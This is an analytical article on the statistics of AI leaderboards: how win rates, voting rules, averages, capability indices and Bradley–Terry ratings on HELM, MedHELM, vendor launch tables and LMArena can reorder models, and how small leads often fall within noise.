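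The reversal violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle from voting theory. With benchmarks as the voters and models as the candidates, the principle requires that the order of two models depend only on how those two compare on each benchmark, not on which other models are entered.

| Other models entered | A's mean win rate | B's mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.33 |
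| Three that score 60 on every benchmark | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Three copies of B, each very slightly worse | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Three copies of A, each very slightly worse | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The second row is arguably an improvement on the first, because B loses narrowly on two benchmarks but wins by 30 points on the third, and its average score is 73 to A's 64. The three added models score between A and B on the benchmark where the gap is large. With many models spread across the range of scores, the win rate starts to reflect margins as well as wins. But this depends on where the other models happen to score, and the last row shows that they can just as easily exaggerate A's lead.

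Reversals can happen only when each of the two models beats the other on at least one benchmark. If A beats B on every benchmark, then on each one it also beats every model that B beats, so its mean win rate stays higher whichever other models are entered.

### Swapped leaders on an early version of HELM

In *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models*, Yotam Perlitz and colleagues at IBM found that the top two models on HELM, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere's XXL model, swapped places depending on whether a smaller Cohere model was on the list. They used the results of 37 models that are now several generations old.

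Perlitz's team expect this to be common because developers often release a model in several sizes. The smaller version tends to have the same strengths as the larger one but to do slightly worse on every benchmark, while rivals beat it on only some. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a slimmed-down successor to the first leaderboard, included three sizes each of Meta's Llama 2, AI21's J2 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous, for example.

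A developer could also do this deliberately, by entering many copies of its model with one mistake added on each benchmark. Leaving out a bad result is even easier, because HELM averaged only the benchmarks a model had scores for. If a model had win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, its mean win rate would rise from 0.6 to 0.9 if its developer never submitted the third result. Perlitz's team do not accuse anyone of doing either.

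They also resampled HELM's test material at random to see how stable the ranking was. Neighbouring models near the top swapped places about 22% of the time, so they called discussion of HELM's top model "pointless". The rest of the ranking was more stable, and models two places apart swapped less than 5% of the time, even with only a quarter of the questions.

Changing the questions would also change an average score, so these resampling results are not strong evidence against the win rate in particular. The evidence against the win rate itself comes from the Cohere swap and the arithmetic.

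### Diverse benchmarks and unstable rankings

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) looked for reversals more systematically, also on models that are now old. They studied 11 leaderboards that rank by win rate: three from HELM, seven from its sister project for image generators, and one for coding. For each, they ranked the top fifth of the models against one another, then searched for the combination of lower-ranked models whose addition would change this order the most.

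On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one top model moved by half the length of the list or more. The changes tended to be larger where the best models differed more from task to task, with a correlation of 0.50 or 0.61 depending on how the change is measured. These are worst cases, because the search picked the entrants that changed the rankings most. An ordinary new model would usually change them much less.

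Zhang and Hardt conclude that a leaderboard has to trade diversity against stability. One task copied a hundred times would give a perfectly stable ranking but no more information than the single task. A broad leaderboard is meant to include tasks on which models differ, and those tasks make reversals possible.

They found a similar trade-off on seven leaderboards that rank by average score. Adding models to such a leaderboard can't reorder the existing ones, so they instead replaced some of the correct answers with random ones. This leaves the expected order of the models on a task unchanged but shrinks the gaps between them, so the task counts for less in the average. By choosing how much noise to add to each task, they could reverse the order of 54% of all pairs of models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which has varied tasks, but only 12% on SuperGLUE, which has similar ones.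 The test was extremely harsh, since it could randomise 99% or more of a task's answers, so it is best read as a test of how much the ranking depends on each task's weight.

### Arrow's theorem

A different way of counting wins might seem to solve the problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some flaw of this kind. With benchmarks as the voters, a good rule should meet four conditions:

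- It gives a consistent overall ranking, whatever the rankings on the individual benchmarks.
- If every benchmark ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the benchmarks rank those two.
- No single benchmark always decides the result.

No rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three models. The mean win rate fails the third, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ranking A above B whenever A wins on more benchmarks meets the third condition but can fail the first, as in Zhang and Hardt's example with nine benchmarks.

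| Number of benchmarks | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |
| 2 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on six of the nine benchmarks, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five. These majority results form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the order of the models on each benchmark. An average uses the scores themselves, and adding models doesn't change the averages of A and B. But averaging treats a point on one benchmark as equal to a point on another.

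The theorem implies only that every rule fails for at least one possible set of rankings, and a particular leaderboard may never produce such a set.

### Alternative voting rules

Adding a new model reverses the order of existing ones much less often under some rules than others. In *Vote'n'Rank*, a toolkit of eight voting rules for leaderboards, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues tested this by starting with two randomly chosen systems and adding the others one at a time. On GLUE, an older language benchmark with 30 systems, the Borda count changed the order of existing systems after about 8 of the 28 additions, while the average score never did. Borda gives the same ranking as the mean win rate when every model has a score on every benchmark.

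The Copeland rule did so fewer than three times. It scores a model by the number of opponents it beats on most benchmarks minus the number that beat it. A large group of near-copies can still affect the result, but a single narrow win or loss matters less. The rule's main drawback is that it produces more ties.

The choice of rule can change a ranking a great deal. GLUE's ranking includes humans, who rose by as many as 13 places when Rofin and colleagues stopped ranking by average. Humans had the best scores on several tasks, so rules that reward first places put them second. Another rule in the toolkit favours the model that comes last least often, which could suit someone who wants to avoid a very bad result on any one task. No rule is right for every user, and developers should not be able to pick one after seeing the scores.

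### When a consistent ranking exists

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, asked how often real benchmarks avoid Arrow's problem. They studied majority voting and tested for three patterns, any one of which guarantees a consistent ranking when the number of voters is odd:

- **Single-peaked:** the models can be lined up so that each voter has one favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. For instance, speed may favour the smallest model and accuracy a large one.
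- **Group-separable:** any set of models can be split into two groups that no voter mixes together. Each voter ranks one group entirely above the other, though voters may differ on which group is on top.
- **Distance-restricted:** any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models.

The voters in this study were mostly different measures of performance on the same questions, rather than different benchmarks. The main data were HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. The measures were four versions of accuracy, plus response time and length. Gordienko's team tried 3,486 combinations of measures and models, which were again older ones. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one of the three patterns held on all 57 subjects.

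Consistent rankings were more common than that, because the patterns guarantee a consistent ranking but are not required for one. Majority voting produced a consistent ranking in 94% of individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. But the four accuracy measures differ only in how strictly they treat the format of an answer, so their agreement is not very informative. The figure was 81% when the three voters were one accuracy measure, time and length. Most of the model sets also had only three to five members, and a circle is more likely in a larger set.

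On OpenML, a collection of more conventional machine-learning tests, only 4 of 80 datasets fitted one of the patterns, though 40 gave a consistent ranking. On another 21, models lower down beat one another in a circle, but one model beat every rival, which is enough for someone who only needs to choose the best. For most of the remaining 19, the method produced a shortlist of models that each beat every model outside it.

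When Gordienko and colleagues averaged models' ranks on accuracy, time and length, they could reverse the order of two models by adding a third in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects. They recommend running these checks before publishing a ranking, which seems sensible. Publishing the table of head-to-head results would let readers do the same.

### HELM's later use of average scores

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) ranks models by mean score, as does the centre's HELM Long Context leaderboard from September 2025, which tests models on very long documents. Neither announcement explains the choice. Unlike a mean win rate, a model's mean score doesn't change when other models are added, but benchmarks on which scores vary widely have more influence on the ranking.

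The Long Context leaderboard has 11 models and five tasks, and its published scores can be used to calculate what the mean win rates would have been. The two methods put different models in second place.

| Task | Gap between best and worst of the 11 models | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one passage | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Questions that combine passages | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
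| Multiple choice about a novel | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Summary of a novel | 0.07 | 0.160 | 0.161 |
| Finding text in a long conversation | 0.16 | 0.208 | 0.215 |
| **Mean score** | | 0.530 (2nd) | 0.519 (5th) |
| **Mean win rate** | | 0.64 (joint 4th) | 0.70 (2nd) |

Scores for combining passages span a range five times as wide as scores for summaries, so combining passages has far more influence on the mean. All 11 models score between 0.11 and 0.18 on summaries, partly because that score measures overlap with a reference text. A user who mainly wants summaries would learn very little from the mean.

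The win rate counts even a tiny lead as a full win. Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five tasks, but two of those wins are by less than 0.01. Each task has only 100 questions, so differences that small could easily be due to chance. The gap between second and fifth place on the mean score could be too.

An evaluator could rescale each task's scores so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. This would give the tasks similar influence, but a new best or worst model would change the scale, so the ranking would again depend on which models are entered. To avoid this, the evaluator could use fixed reference points, either by setting 0 at the level of random guessing and 1 at a perfect score, or by calculating win rates against a fixed list of opponents. A fixed list becomes less useful as models improve, because eventually they all beat every opponent on it. When models have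 not all faced the same opponents, the evaluator could also use Bradley–Terry ratings, which adjust for the strength of each opponent.

### MedHELM and the choice of a hospital model

The win rate is still in use in medicine. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) compares nine models on 37 benchmarks. MedHELM's developers worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 medical tasks, from suggesting diagnoses to writing notes and assigning billing codes. They then chose or built benchmarks to cover each of the list's 22 subcategories.

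| Model | Mean win rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.68 |

The best model's win rate is almost three times the worst's, but their average scores are only 0.07 apart. A hospital manager who saw just the win rates might think Gemini 1.5 Pro was hopeless. MedHELM reports both measures, which makes that mistake less likely.

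A model's win rate also depends on which other models are in the table. The team tested three small open models separately, on the public benchmarks only. If the main table had included three more models that lost every comparison, DeepSeek R1's win rate would have risen from 0.66 to 0.75 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.23 to 0.44.

A similar problem affects the paper's conclusion that general benchmarks cannot reliably predict medical performance. The paper cites GPT-4o, which fell from the 80th percentile on general leaderboards to the 56th on MedHELM, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from the 86th to the 44th. The MedHELM percentiles are ranks among nine models. No rank among nine corresponds to the 80th or 86th percentile, so the general figures seem to come from a different set of models. Some of each model's fall may therefore reflect stronger competition.

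Results by type of work are more useful to a hospital than either overall column. The models scored 0.74–0.85 on writing clinical notes and 0.76–0.89 on communicating with patients, but only 0.53–0.63 on administration. They did badly on medical calculations and billing codes. DeepSeek R1 was best at patient communication and o3-mini at supporting clinical decisions, a difference that could decide a hospital's choice between them despite their tie at 0.66. Even these results can rest on little evidence, since 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark.

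For the 13 benchmarks that require free text, a jury of three AI models graded the answers. Its agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly better than the clinicians' agreement with one another (0.43). This supports using the jury, but the clinicians' frequent disagreement suggests that the answers are hard to grade consistently. The comparison covered only 56 answers from two benchmarks.

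Low scores don't always mean poor medical knowledge. In an early test of six models, Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Microsoft model often lost points by declining to answer sensitive questions or ignoring formatting instructions. A win rate counts both as ordinary losses, even though a hospital might be able to fix the formatting with a better prompt, while a refusal could make the model useless for some jobs.

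The newest of the nine models dates from February 2025, so a hospital choosing a model in late 2026 should not rely on this ranking. The benchmarks will stay useful for longer, because fourteen of them use private datasets, which developers are unlikely to have trained on, and researchers can submit new models for testing. A hospital could shortlist models by their scores on its intended task, then test them on its own records. It would still need to check how serious the models' mistakes are, because a wrong billing code and a missed diagnosis can each lose a model one win.

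## Launch tables that report the number of benchmarks led

Stanford gives every model on HELM the same tests. A developer launching a model usually publishes its own table and chooses the benchmarks, the rivals and many of the test settings. The headline is often the number of benchmarks on which the new model has the best score.

In December 2023, Google's *Introducing Gemini* reported that Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, led on 30 of 32 benchmarks. It led on all 20 that tested images, video or speech, and on 10 of the 12 that tested text and reasoning. For someone who needed only text, the relevant share was therefore 83% rather than the overall 94%.

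Google also claimed some very small leads. Its technical report, which HackerNoon republished, says that Gemini Ultra outperformed the state of the art on 150 questions from American mathematics competitions. Gemini Ultra answered 32% correctly and GPT-4 answered 30%, a difference of three questions.

A model leads on a benchmark only if it beats every other model in the row. Leaving a rival's cell empty can therefore increase the number of benchmarks the launched model leads, but can never reduce it.

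### Two launch tables from late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of 3 September 2026, compares Astra with an older OpenAI model, three Claude models from Anthropic and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison has 34 rows on capabilities and another six on alignment. The share of capability rows that Astra leads depends heavily on which rows are counted.

| Rows counted | Number of rows | Astra has the best score |
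|---|---|---|
| All capability rows | 34 | 28 (82%) |
| Rows with a score from at least one other developer | 26 | 20 (77%) |
| Rows with a score for all six models | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| Rows with a score for Claude Fable 5.1, against that model alone | 16 | 14 (88%) |

Astra was a strong model. It scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, where the best rival shown scored 30.2%. But three of its 20 leads over other developers, and two of its losses, were by less than one percentage point.

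Some of the empty cells have innocent explanations. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 only two days earlier, and OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science benchmarks because the models refuse most of the questions. A biologist who needed those questions answered would count the refusals as losses, so for that user the empty cells understate Astra's advantage.

Anthropic published a shorter table on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, by the technology blogger Jeroen Vonk (2026), the table has 14 rows, and Fable 5.2 leads 12 or 13 of them, depending on how AA-Briefcase is counted. AA-Briefcase is a test of knowledge work with two scores. Fable leads on one, but Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 leads on the other, an Elo rating, by 1800 to 1785. On the usual Elo scale, a 15-point lead means Opus should win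 about 52% of comparisons.

Fable's one clear loss is on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, where it scored 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%. Astra had taken the lead on that benchmark in September with 41.4% and held it for less than ten weeks. The table includes only two models from other developers, Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, and seven of its 14 rows lack a score for at least one of them.

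### Refusals and fallback models

In the cybersecurity and biology rows, the Fable column shows the scores of Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with looser safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. OpenAI did the same for Fable in two rows of its own table. These scores fairly measure what the model can do, but most customers will not get that performance.

When Fable declines a task, a different Claude model can answer instead, and the evaluator has to decide whether to credit Fable for the answer. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results both ways. Counting every task that needed a fallback as a failure lowers Fable 5.1's score on the company's overall index from 67.9% to 66.9%. On SRE Bench, where a fallback model helped with 195 of 262 tasks, the score drops from 22.9% to 10.7%.

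A third option is to leave such tasks out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI noted that Fable's result excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback. How evaluators treat these tasks can change the order of models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which the earlier Fable 5 ranked first on the questions it answered itself, but significantly lower when the evaluators counted refusals as failures.

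The same article describes another cause of empty cells. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

### Prompts, computing budgets and graders

Most current models have an effort setting, which controls how much computation they spend on a task. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 45.3% at its High setting, just below Opus 5.5's best score of 45.5%. At the more expensive Xhigh setting, Fable scored 49.1%. Anthropic could therefore report a narrow loss or a clear win for Fable, depending on which effort setting it chose.

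OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort setting. This is reasonable if users can choose the setting, but the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. On FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction asking for "clean, mergeable code", which is close to what the benchmark rewards. Astra still narrowly lost both FrontierCode rows. For a medical benchmark, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers.

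Developers often report scores for rivals' models that they did not measure themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public leaderboards. The test settings can therefore differ between scores in the same row of a table.

On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, the software company Vellum reports that Fable 5 scored 24.7% in Anthropic's setup, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4%. In OpenAI's table, Sol has the same 22.4% but Fable 5 has only 21.4%, so each company's table puts its own model ahead. Both gaps are smaller than the standard error, which Vellum gives as 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so neither company has shown that its model is better.

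### Counting small leads as ties

If two models score p₁ and p₂ on n questions, and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

An evaluator could call any lead smaller than 1.96 standard errors a tie. Rearranging the formula gives the number of questions needed before a given lead counts as a win:

n = 3.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

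The table applies this to four of Astra's leads over other developers.

| Benchmark | Astra | Best rival | Questions needed | Questions in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.1% | 73.8% | about 164,000 | far fewer |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 91.5% | 90.8% | about 12,600 | 1,266 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96.0% | 95.3% | about 6,500 | 198 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% | 52 | apparently 41 |

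All four become ties. The FrontierMath tie is the most surprising, because Astra led by almost ten points. The published percentages fit a test of 41 problems, of which Astra solved 40 and Fable 5.1 solved 36. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable did, it would have four wins and no losses, which gives a p-value of 12.5% on the sign test.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of questions for most rows, so applying the formula to all 20 leads over other developers requires assuming one. If every benchmark had 200 questions, nine of the leads would be distinguishable from noise. With 500 or 1,000 questions, 13 would be. These counts are slightly too low, because models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the difference between their scores less noisy. If the correlation between their answers were 0.5, the count would rise to 11 with 200 questions and 14 with 1,000. The calculation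 is only approximate for benchmarks that give partial credit.

The rule also turns Astra's two narrow losses on FrontierCode into ties, so it is not biased against Astra. The large wins on computer security and ARC-AGI-3 still count as wins.

### Benchmark selection

Suppose a developer tests its model on 30 benchmarks against an equally good rival and wins 15. If it publishes only those 15, the table will show its model leading on every benchmark. Nobody outside the company can tell how often this happens, because the table doesn't show that other benchmarks were run.

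A fuller document sometimes shows what a launch table left out. According to Vonk, Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.2 in the launch table only on AA-Briefcase's Elo rating. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviewed the charts from both the announcement and the model card in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Opus also wins on GDPval-AA, another test of professional work. The table therefore seems to omit GDPval-AA. Anthropic makes both models, so it had no obvious reason to hide this result and may just have wanted a shorter table.

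Developers can also write the tests. Five of the 34 rows in OpenAI's table are internal benchmarks, and Astra leads all five. Internal tests do have the advantage of being less likely to have leaked into training data, and OpenAI built one of them from 20 recent software vulnerabilities for that reason.

Which model leads a benchmark can also depend on how it is scored. Anthropic's system card says that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Mythos 5.1 would win a row that counts correct answers, but it falls slightly behind Mythos 5, within the margin of error, if the score subtracts incorrect ones.

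OpenAI deserves some credit for including benchmarks that Astra lost, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra trailed three Claude models by more than six points.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated the rank correlation for each pair among 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

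Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the structure behind these correlations. This finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then the next best sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance. The benchmarks that dominated this component all had positive weights of similar size, so it looks like general capability.

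The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. Claude models had the five highest scores on it and OpenAI models the five lowest, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components were consistent with noise.

Epoch's data had many gaps because few models have been run on every test. Epoch kept models with at least eight scores and estimated the missing ones from the five most similar models. These estimates may make the data look more orderly than they are. Including both old and new models also raises the correlations, because almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one.

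Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 analyses, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one by Ilić that found a single factor. A factor analysis can't find an ability that no benchmark measures, and the blog attributes the conflict partly to sets of tests that covered too few kinds of ability.

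Turning these correlations into an effective number of targets requires first converting each correlation r between scores into a correlation between wins. If scores follow a bell curve and the two models are drawn at random, the correlation between wins is (2/π) × arcsin(r). The formula from the first section then gives the following.

| Correlation between scores | Effective number, 15 benchmarks | Effective number, 30 benchmarks |
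|---|---|---|
| 0.73 (Epoch's median) | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 (roughly what a first component with half the variance implies) | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 (an assumed value for close rivals) | 5.4 | 6.4 |

The last row is probably the most relevant to a launch table. Two leading models released in the same season have similar general capability, so their differences depend more on what each developer worked on. In every row, doubling the number of benchmarks adds one effective target or less.

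### Combined capability indices

If benchmarks mostly measure one thing, an evaluator can try to estimate it directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares to item response theory, which exam boards use to put different tests on one scale. Each model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is

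score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s_b × (C_m − D_b)))

The fitting procedure produces the values that best match all the known scores. Benchmarks have no fixed weights. Each has the most influence on models near its difficulty, where its curve is steep, and very little on models that score close to its maximum. The index uses the size of each lead and does not count an empty cell as a win for any model.

ECI's units are harder to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a critique from August 2026, compares them to IQ points, whose spacing depends on modelling assumptions. The set of benchmarks also changes, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported seven additions in July. ECI's largest limitation is that it has only one dimension, so it can't represent Claudiness or any other specialised strength. Its median correlation with individual benchmarks is 0.90,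 but its correlation with one of them is only 0.46.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, uses a fixed set of tests instead. Version 5, launched in October 2026, combines nine evaluations. The choice of tests affects the score. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 and 57 on version 5.0.1.

On the new version of the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 is first with 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That rise hides a lack of progress in coding, since the two Astra models score the same on Artificial Analysis' separate coding index. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the main index but lost three on coding, mostly because it left key facts out of its answers on one test.

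GPT-6.2 Astra also comes second on a test of factual knowledge, but its hallucination rate there, which is how often it guesses when it doesn't know the answer, is 59%. For someone looking up drug doses, that rate matters more than the five extra points. Cost is also measured separately. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a cost of $26.54 per index task for the top-ranked model, about four times that of GPT-6 Astra, and a time of 44 minutes per task.

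### What a general score predicts about a specific use

The strong common factor is also the best argument for quoting a single figure. If benchmarks were unrelated, a high average would not help predict performance on an untested task. With a correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, a model that is one standard deviation ahead in general capability has about an 88% chance of winning on a new benchmark from the same population. An index is therefore a good way to rule out weak models, and a long run of benchmark wins over a much weaker rival is informative for the same reason.

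For a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation, the chance is only 55%. Most buyers are choosing between two or three leading models, where the lead is closer to this size.

How far the factor extends to unusual tasks depends on why it exists. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on every task, so improving at one task improves performance on the others. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Both worlds produce nearly the same benchmark data, but in the contingent one a model may do badly at a job its developer never trained it for. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

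Relative rank is also weak evidence of whether a model is good enough for real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

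## LMArena and GDPval: win rates from human judges

Most benchmarks in a launch table have answers that a program can check. For open-ended tasks, such as writing a cover letter or a business plan, evaluators often ask people which of two answers they prefer and report how often each side wins. LMArena (originally Chatbot Arena, now Arena) uses members of the public as judges, and OpenAI's GDPval uses paid professionals.

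### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to LMArena types a request and sees answers from two unnamed AI models. The visitor picks the better answer, calls it a tie or says both are bad. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called LMArena one of the most influential leaderboards for language models.

LMArena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into one rating R for each AI model. The chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

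P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

With a 400-point lead, A should win ten times for every loss. A 100-point lead gives A a 64% chance of winning, and a 50-point lead gives it 57%. On 4 May 2026, only 50 points separated the first model on the leaderboard from the fiftieth, so the leader should have lost to the fiftieth about 43% of the time. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) puts the leader's chance of winning at 53%, which is what the formula gives with e in place of 10.

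The fitting procedure chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. At the best fit, the formula predicts each model's actual number of wins, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one, and adding a few weak rivals can't by itself improve a model's position, whereas it could under HELM's mean win rate.

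Near-copies cause a smaller problem here than they did on HELM. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predicted. They attribute this to voters judging near-copies on the few details that differ. If "decisive" refers to the logarithm of the odds, a predicted 57% chance of winning would really be about 60%. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard order, but the error matters to a developer who wants to know how much a new version improves on the old one.

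### Differences between languages

The formula also assumes that one rating per model fits all users. Suppose that 80% of votes come from English speakers, who prefer model A to model B 70% of the time, and 20% come from Polish speakers, who prefer A only 30% of the time. A wins 62% of all votes, which puts it 85 points ahead of B, but a leaderboard for Polish speakers would put it 147 points behind.

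Moondra's team looked for such disagreements in 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They found that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. Votes can cancel at this rate without any disagreement between groups. If A beats B in 64 of every 100 votes, as a rating gap of 100 points would predict, its 36 losses cancel 36 of its wins, so 72% of the votes cancel.

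The team then fitted 388 rankings to votes grouped by language, language family, task and combinations of these. Within language groups, votes agreed far more closely with the fitted ranking, and the gap between the highest and lowest ratings was about a hundred times as wide as in the global ranking. Some models' ranks also changed a lot. Grok 4, one of the top five overall, ranked last of the 52 models on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

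Much of the extra agreement is probably an artefact of small groups. Moondra and colleagues found some votes where the favourite had at least a 70% chance of winning, so the global ratings span at least 147 points. If the spread were a hundred times wider, the odds of the top model beating the bottom one would be more than 10^36 to one, and no group of people is that consistent. Some groups had as few as 50 votes to rank up to 52 models, and if a model wins its only vote, its best-fitting rating is infinite. In Italian creative writing, the procedure ranked four models even though voters had compared them only in two separate pairs.

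The language groups had wider spreads than groups of votes chosen at random or cast in the same hour, which suggests that overfitting is not the whole explanation. But that comparison is fair only between groups of similar size, and the team scored each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it.

They report that five rankings cover over 96% of votes, while the global ranking covers 21%. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability, apparently 65%. But a vote counts if any one of the five rankings covers it, so five random rankings with large gaps between models would cover 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%, of votes. Two rankings with gaps that large would cover every vote if one was the reverse of the other. A more informative test would use the language of the request to choose a ranking in advance, then check its predictions on votes left out of the fitting.

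Larger language groups give better evidence that model rankings differ by language. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses the same data but only the four most common languages (English, Polish, Russian and Chinese). It lists the pairs of models whose order reverses most often between languages, so the list doesn't show how common reversals are overall. Still, a company that serves Polish customers would be wise to check the Polish votes before relying on the global rating.

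### Users with different favourites

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues object to the assumption of one shared ranking on more general grounds in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026). They imagine two populations choosing among six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the second, ten equal groups have more varied tastes that produce the same 60–40 result for every pair.

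LMArena would rank model a first and model f last in both populations, because the votes look identical. If each user then tries the top three models, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the first find only the three models they like least.

The proposed remedy is local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, no more than 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, more than the limit of a third. Replacing c with f fixes the problem.

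To build such a list, Haghtalab and colleagues choose a few models that suit many users, set those users aside, and repeat the process for users who are still poorly served. This requires several linked comparisons from each user, and the platform has to use earlier answers to choose which models to show next. LMArena's published votes don't identify the voter, so nobody can simply apply the new method to those votes.

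The mathematical guarantee is also weak. It raises the limit from 1/k to roughly 16/k, so it rules nothing out for a list of 16 models or fewer. The method did much better in simulations with artificial users based on LMArena votes in 20 categories of request, where its rankings satisfied local stability at every length. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed only for the top four and top five, and only when users within a category had fairly similar tastes. The objection is sound in principle, but the simulations suggest that the practical harm to users who try several models may be modest.

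### Two votes and first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how few votes they had to remove to change the top-ranked model. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. In an older set of Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another.

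| Data | Results removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
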